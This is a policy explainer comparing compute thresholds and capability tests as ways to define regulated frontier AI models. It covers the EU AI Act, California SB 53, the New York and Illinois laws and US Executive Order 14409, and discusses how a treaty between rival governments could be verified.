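| Claim | Could a rival government confirm it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A publicly available model can do a particular task | Yes, by getting the model to do it |
| An open-weight model scores lower than a safe reference model on an agreed test | Yes, by running both models |
| The public version of a model is the one that inspectors tested | Roughly, by repeating the tests |
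| A secret or military model is the one that inspectors tested | Not reliably, if the state is willing to tamper with its chips |
| A model is incapable of a dangerous task | No, except when it is clearly weaker than a model already known to be safe |
| No country has a better model than those it has declared | No, though intelligence work might provide clues |

Governments could base an agreement on the first three claims now. For example, they could require strong safeguards on any public model that has shown it can break into a protected network. They couldn't yet verify that no model anywhere has that ability, or that a particular list includes the world's best models.

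MIRI says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if governments agreed to slow development. The first such agreement would have to rely on something other than capability tests, probably chips.

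## How do laws and proposals combine the two definitions?

Domestic lawmakers can demand documents from developers and fine those who lie, which makes their job easier than a treaty inspector's. Most have still preferred counting operations to testing models. The European Union and three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI that set a fixed compute threshold. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI uses a secret test instead.

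| Text | What it aims to cover | How officials identify it | Who can change the threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models as capable as the most advanced | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | The European Commission | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Models at the frontier that might cause a catastrophe | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The legislature, after yearly advice | Mainly the developer, which reports to the state |
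| New York's RAISE Act | Models that might cause a catastrophe | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 | Mainly the developer, which reports to a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Models that might cause a catastrophe | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2029 | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | A classified test | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, if the developer volunteers |

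### The European Union starts from rank

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mostly means those with "high-impact capabilities". *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, which makes the definition both relative and strict.

The compute threshold is much looser. Under the AI Act Service Desk's official text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much, and dozens of models are above the threshold, though few of them match the most capable models.

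Maldonado explains that developers can rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This narrows the group again, but it could exclude a dangerous model that others have overtaken. The Commission might be able to keep such a model in the group, because it can designate one with an equivalent "impact" even if its capabilities have fallen behind. It considers factors such as test scores, model size and number of users.

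### The American states add danger as a second step

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes by the developer, so these states have rejected the advice to count only pre-training.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), then addresses dangerous capabilities. A company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework in which it sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" and explains how it tests for them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident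 must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The law excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source *other than a foundation model*. A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds nothing because rival models give the same help. Unlike some companies' thresholds, the second step isn't relative to what rival models can do.

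California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They knew the first step would miss models behind the frontier, which they wrote might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. GLM-5.3 can attack major browsers, so that law may already be needed, at least for hacking.

New York's original RAISE Act was somewhat wider in that it also covered distilled models. It was narrower in that a model's training also had to cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day. A bipartisan draft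 in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

The figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that the order contained two definitions. One described models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make weapons. The other was a placeholder until officials wrote detailed criteria. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the same month, also used 10²⁶, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. The state laws kept the larger number and dropped the biological one, so none of the three would cover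 a narrow model for designing viruses.

### A secret test for hacking

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes close to an absolute definition of "frontier". It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

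The order does not require a covered model to be general-purpose, large or new. A specialised hacking model could therefore qualify, but a model that could help make a biological weapon could not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The NSA could raise the threshold whenever the leading models improve, so outsiders can't tell whether it stays fixed.

The table compares how the texts treat four hypothetical models. The last column assumes that models able to hack at an expert level are above the NSA's threshold and that their developers take part.

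| Model | EU AI Act | State laws | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current leader, with 10²⁷ FLOP, is poor at hacking | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A former leader, with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is expert at hacking | Covered, unless its developer shows that it has fallen behind | Covered | Covered |
| A small imitation of the former leader, with 10²⁴ FLOP, is also expert at hacking | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Covered |
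| An ordinary model, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is poor at hacking | Covered, unless its developer shows that it is behind | Not covered | Not covered |

The order separates dangerous models from harmless ones in every row, but only because the danger in this example is hacking and everyone has volunteered.

### What makes a good legal definition?

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues borrow criteria for legal definitions from legal scholarship. A definition should cover everything that needs regulation and nothing that doesn't. It should be precise enough to determine whether it covers a given case, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology advances. For AI, they add that developers should be able to find out before training whether the rules will apply.

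No definition does well on all of these. A compute threshold is precise and practical, and developers can plan around it, but it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. A definition based on risk would cover the right models in principle, but applying it would take a lot of effort. The classified test may measure hacking ability well and can't easily leak into training data, but developers can't read it. They can ask the government about a model under development, which gives them some warning.

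Vague definitions cause problems even when the regulator is sensible. *Legal Considerations* warns that some companies would follow rules that don't apply to them, while others would break rules by accident and be punished. The word "foundation" is also vague. All three state laws require a broad data set and a wide range of tasks, without stating how broad or how wide. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead list types of model or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics, but they don't find any of their options fully satisfying.

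SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider a similar list when it reviews the law's definitions each year: whether developers can know in advance that they qualify, how complicated it is to decide, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. Few AI laws address verification so directly. The department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first review as due by 1 January 2027.

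### Changing the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while larger runs on better hardware are a reason to raise it. Raising it seems more faithful to the Act, since the underlying definition is relative, but the threshold would then no longer cover some models that are more dangerous than any that existed when lawmakers chose the number.

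So far the Commission has done neither. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The official text of Article 51 after those amendments still has 10²⁵ FLOP and shows no changes.

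California's department can only make recommendations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the legislature has to adopt any new definition. A legislature has more democratic authority than an agency, but it is slower and has many other things to do.

Federal agencies can also be slow. *Legal Considerations* estimates that an ordinary American rule takes several months to several years, because the agency has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them. A White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If methods become ten times more efficient each year and the process takes 18 months, developers will need about 1/32 as much compute for a given capability by the end. Agencies can skip some steps when they have a good reason, and did so for a rule on AI chip exports in October 2023.

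Courts can overturn an agency's definition. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In an earlier case, manufacturers argued that a motor of more than one horsepower was too powerful to be a "small electric motor". The court accepted the Department of Energy's limit of three horsepower because the law was unclear and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would choose the reading it found more faithful to the law. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without clearly letting an agency define them, companies could challenge the agency's compute threshold in the same way.

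Updating the compute threshold may not be enough. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. Training compute could also become obsolete as a measure if developers get more of their improvements from inference. An agency allowed to change only the number of operations could not then fix the problem.

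### Who can check

The European Commission has the strongest powers in these laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, fine them for misleading answers, and evaluate models itself if the answers aren't good enough. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Some requests, about security and outside testing, reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

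The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast of about 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 is right, that is roughly one person for every two models. A threshold that covers dozens of harmless models takes up staff time that could go to examining dangerous ones.

The American states depend more on what developers disclose. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a state office, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This requirement is modest, but outsiders will know which companies acknowledge that they are covered, and they can ask about a company that runs a very large data centre but isn't on the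 list.

Illinois goes further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors get access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. They check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. A company that wrongly claims to be below 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't hire an auditor, so the audits don't check that claim.

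The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends adding assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experience in the field and don't depend on money from AI developers. These assessors would probably catch some mistakes, but they wouldn't do much to convince China, since many of the centres work for the US Department of Defense.

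None of these arrangements lets one government check another. The state laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which a rival government would most want to inspect. Treaty negotiators could still borrow the ways these laws and earlier proposals combine the two definitions.

### Compute first, then capability tests

The most common combination uses compute to choose which models to examine and capability to decide what happens to them. California's SB 53 and the EU's presumption both work this way, but the EU's second step compares a model with the most capable models, while California's is about danger.

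The first step saves a lot of work. Inspectors can check it by counting chips, and they need to test only the models that pass it. But a dangerous model has to get through both steps before anyone acts:

chance of catching a dangerous model = chance that it is above the compute threshold × chance that the test detects the danger

Suppose 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the test detects 90% of those. The rule then catches 72% of dangerous models. If better methods reduce the share above the threshold to 30%, the rule catches 27%, and even a perfect test would catch only 30%. Regulators who find that they are missing dangerous models should therefore re-examine the threshold before paying for better tests.

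This is also an argument for a low threshold, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to be tested, whereas a dangerous one below it isn't tested at all. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore better than the states' 10²⁶, provided the test is quick.

The result of the second step depends a lot on who has to prove what. Nobody can easily prove that a model lacks an ability, so if developers have to prove it, many harmless models will stay under the rules. If the regulator has to prove danger, some dangerous models will escape the rules. The EU makes the developer argue that its model is behind the leaders, which is easier to show than safety. California lets the developer choose the test and the passing mark, though it can punish false statements. Neither approach would satisfy a rival government. A treaty would need tests that both sides agreed on in advance, and for secret models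 it would have the same tampering problems that make such tests unreliable today.

### A compute threshold that falls

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a compute threshold could fall automatically, according to new models' scores on standard tests. They compare this to the way American laws adjust amounts of money for inflation. One version might work as follows:

1. Regulators choose a set of tests and record the scores of the first models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.
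2. Each year, they look for the model that has reached the same scores with the least compute.
3. If that model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this becomes the new threshold.

The rule would keep covering roughly the same abilities, which suits the absolute definition. Developers would know the threshold at the start of each year. Each update would come late, though, because the model in which regulators first saw the better method would have been below the old threshold. Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the most efficient model they know of.

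The rule also depends on information that companies increasingly keep to themselves. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would have another reason not to publish the method. Lowering the threshold at a fixed rate would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to guess the rate. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an unchanged threshold would be almost five times too high after three years, and if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times too high over the same period.

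Regulators could avoid covering older, less efficient models by applying each year's threshold only to models trained that year. They could then count any later training under the threshold for the year in which it happens.

In May 2024, California's Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. The second test would have accounted for better training methods without a formula for adjusting the threshold. But developers would have had to predict their models' performance, and they might have disagreed with the state about what was reasonable to expect. Lawmakers removed this test after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, and the governor vetoed the final version.

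For treaty inspectors, the main drawback is that the threshold would eventually fall to a size they couldn't monitor.

### Everything above the best model shown to be safe

Anderljung and colleagues also consider covering only models that exceed the most capable one known to lack dangerous capabilities, since weaker models should lack them too.

This rule combines the two definitions more closely than any current law does. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 70, though nobody knows this yet. The best model scores 60, and testers show that it is safe, so the rule covers models above 60. At first it works like a relative rule, because only a new leader can score above 60. Then a developer makes a model that scores 80, and testers can't show that it is safe. The limit stays at 60, or rises to 68 if testers clear a model with that score. When the leaders later reach 120, the rule still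 covers the model that scored 80. A relative rule that covered only models within 30 points of the leader would have dropped it.

The limit rises as long as models are safe and stops rising when they aren't, so no one has to decide in advance where danger begins. This is a considerable advantage for governments that can't agree on a capability threshold.

The rule depends on correctly testing the model that sets the limit. If testers wrongly clear that model, they also exempt every weaker model, including others that are dangerous. A model can also have a low overall score and still be dangerous in one area, so regulators would need a separate limit for each kind of danger. Anderljung and colleagues were mostly worried about applying the rule before training. A planned model might use less compute than the safe one and still surpass it because of a better algorithm or better data. To predict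 this, regulators would have to understand the developer's methods, which developers keep secret.

It is more practical as a rule about releasing models, because governments could compare new public models with a shared open-weight reference. It would still cover many models in late 2026, because testers can't easily clear any model near the frontier in biology or hacking. Secret models would be as hard to check as under any other capability rule.

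*Legal Considerations* describes a related approach that covers models regulators don't yet understand. American chemical law already works somewhat like this, since companies need a licence to make a chemical that isn't on the government's list of familiar ones. But a familiar chemical can still be poisonous. An AI rule of this kind would stop covering a dangerous model once regulators had studied it enough, so another rule would have to cover the model from then on.

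### Exempting small models

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought it could be appropriate to exempt every model trained with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more. Universities and start-ups would then know that the rules didn't apply to them. They wanted the exemption to cover only models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and at the time it was plausible that every model below the threshold met that condition.

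A blanket exemption for models below a compute threshold holds up less well over time than a threshold used as a filter, because it prevents regulators from covering smaller models by other means. In the EU, the threshold is only one way to identify a model, and the Commission can also designate models below it. An exemption would be safer if it expired every year unless regulators renewed it.

Open-weight models create another gap. One developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publish it, and another could add 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither developer would have used more than 10²⁶. Under the state laws, the model would apparently qualify as a frontier model, but it is less clear that anyone would be its "frontier developer", because that term depends on how much compute a person has used or intends to use. Anderljung and colleagues propose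 some minimal requirements for publishing models trained with up to one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold.

Some lawmakers have tried to exempt cheap models instead. The final version of SB 1047 required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. If a run of 10²⁶ operations initially costs $100 million and chips perform 49% more operations per dollar each year, the same run costs about $30 million after three years. The cost requirement would then exempt every run below about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous capability was falling. The cost requirement would also be harder for outsiders to check, since they would need to know what the developer should have paid as well as how many operations it performed.

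The state laws' revenue limit is easy to check but has little to do with danger. A small company with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. That could be a sensible way to protect start-ups from paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty, because a government could run its secret project through a company with no revenue.

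### A band just beyond the state of the art

A treaty could also let developers advance in steps. For example, governments could allow training runs up to three times as large as the previous record, but only under international supervision, and ban anything larger until they have tested the results. With Grok 4 as the record, the supervised band would run from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty also has a supervised band, but at a fixed level far below the state of the art.

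This would be the easiest of the five designs to verify because very few developers could train in the band, and they would need so many chips that inspectors could tolerate large gaps in their records. It would cover each new leading model before anyone knew what the model could do, but would leave out every model behind the record, including those that were already dangerous.

It also limits compute rather than capability. If methods improve tenfold in a year, a run three times the size of the last one produces a model that would have taken 30 times as much compute with the old methods. To keep the improvement to threefold, governments would have to set the ceiling at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the previous run used. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller runs each year, and the band would no longer be beyond the state of the art by any measure based on chips.

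This rule would also give developers a reason to overstate their training compute, whereas most rules give them a reason to understate it. A country that exaggerated the size of its last run would raise the ceiling for its next one, so inspectors would have to confirm that the record run was as large as declared.

### Is the number arbitrary?

Maldonado argues that the current thresholds have no strong technical basis. When the White House chose the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in 2023, no model on the market had used that much, but many will have by the end of the decade. She also notes that developers can shrink a large model or train a small one to imitate it, so two models with identical abilities may face different rules.

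*Legal Considerations* does give a reason for the number. The most capable models at the time had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁶ was clearly beyond what anyone had tried. It was a sensible relative threshold for 2023. But when the states copied it into laws of 2025 and 2026, Grok 3 had already passed it, so it no longer marked the frontier, and nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that level.

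Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also wants a federal definition that changes with the technology and ideally depends on capability, although he considers compute a workable proxy. His own definition is relative, and in May 2026 he counted seven models as frontier, though someone else could reasonably have counted three or ten. His list included DeepSeek V4, even though the best open-weight models were a few months behind the leaders.

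A list of dangerous capabilities would also be open to dispute. Anderljung and colleagues suggest letting expert regulators write and revise it, but worry that the regulators would keep adding to it. Lawmakers could limit this by naming the factors regulators must consider, such as how many people a capability might harm, how likely that harm is, and how much the model adds to the risk. Anderljung and colleagues expect estimating these factors to be extremely difficult and contentious.

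Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are crude. They value them because a company can tell whether it will cross one before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a capability-based definition, a company might learn only at the end of training that it should have had special security from the beginning. Any company that can afford a very large run can also usually afford the compliance paperwork.

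How much this matters depends on the duty. A developer can publish test results or add safeguards after training, so capability is a better basis for rules about release. But rules on guarding the weights against theft, or a ban on training the model, have to apply before the model is finished. Much of SB 53 concerns what companies publish when they release a model, so Maldonado's proposal would suit those parts fairly well. A treaty that limits training would still need a number that inspectors could check while the chips were running.
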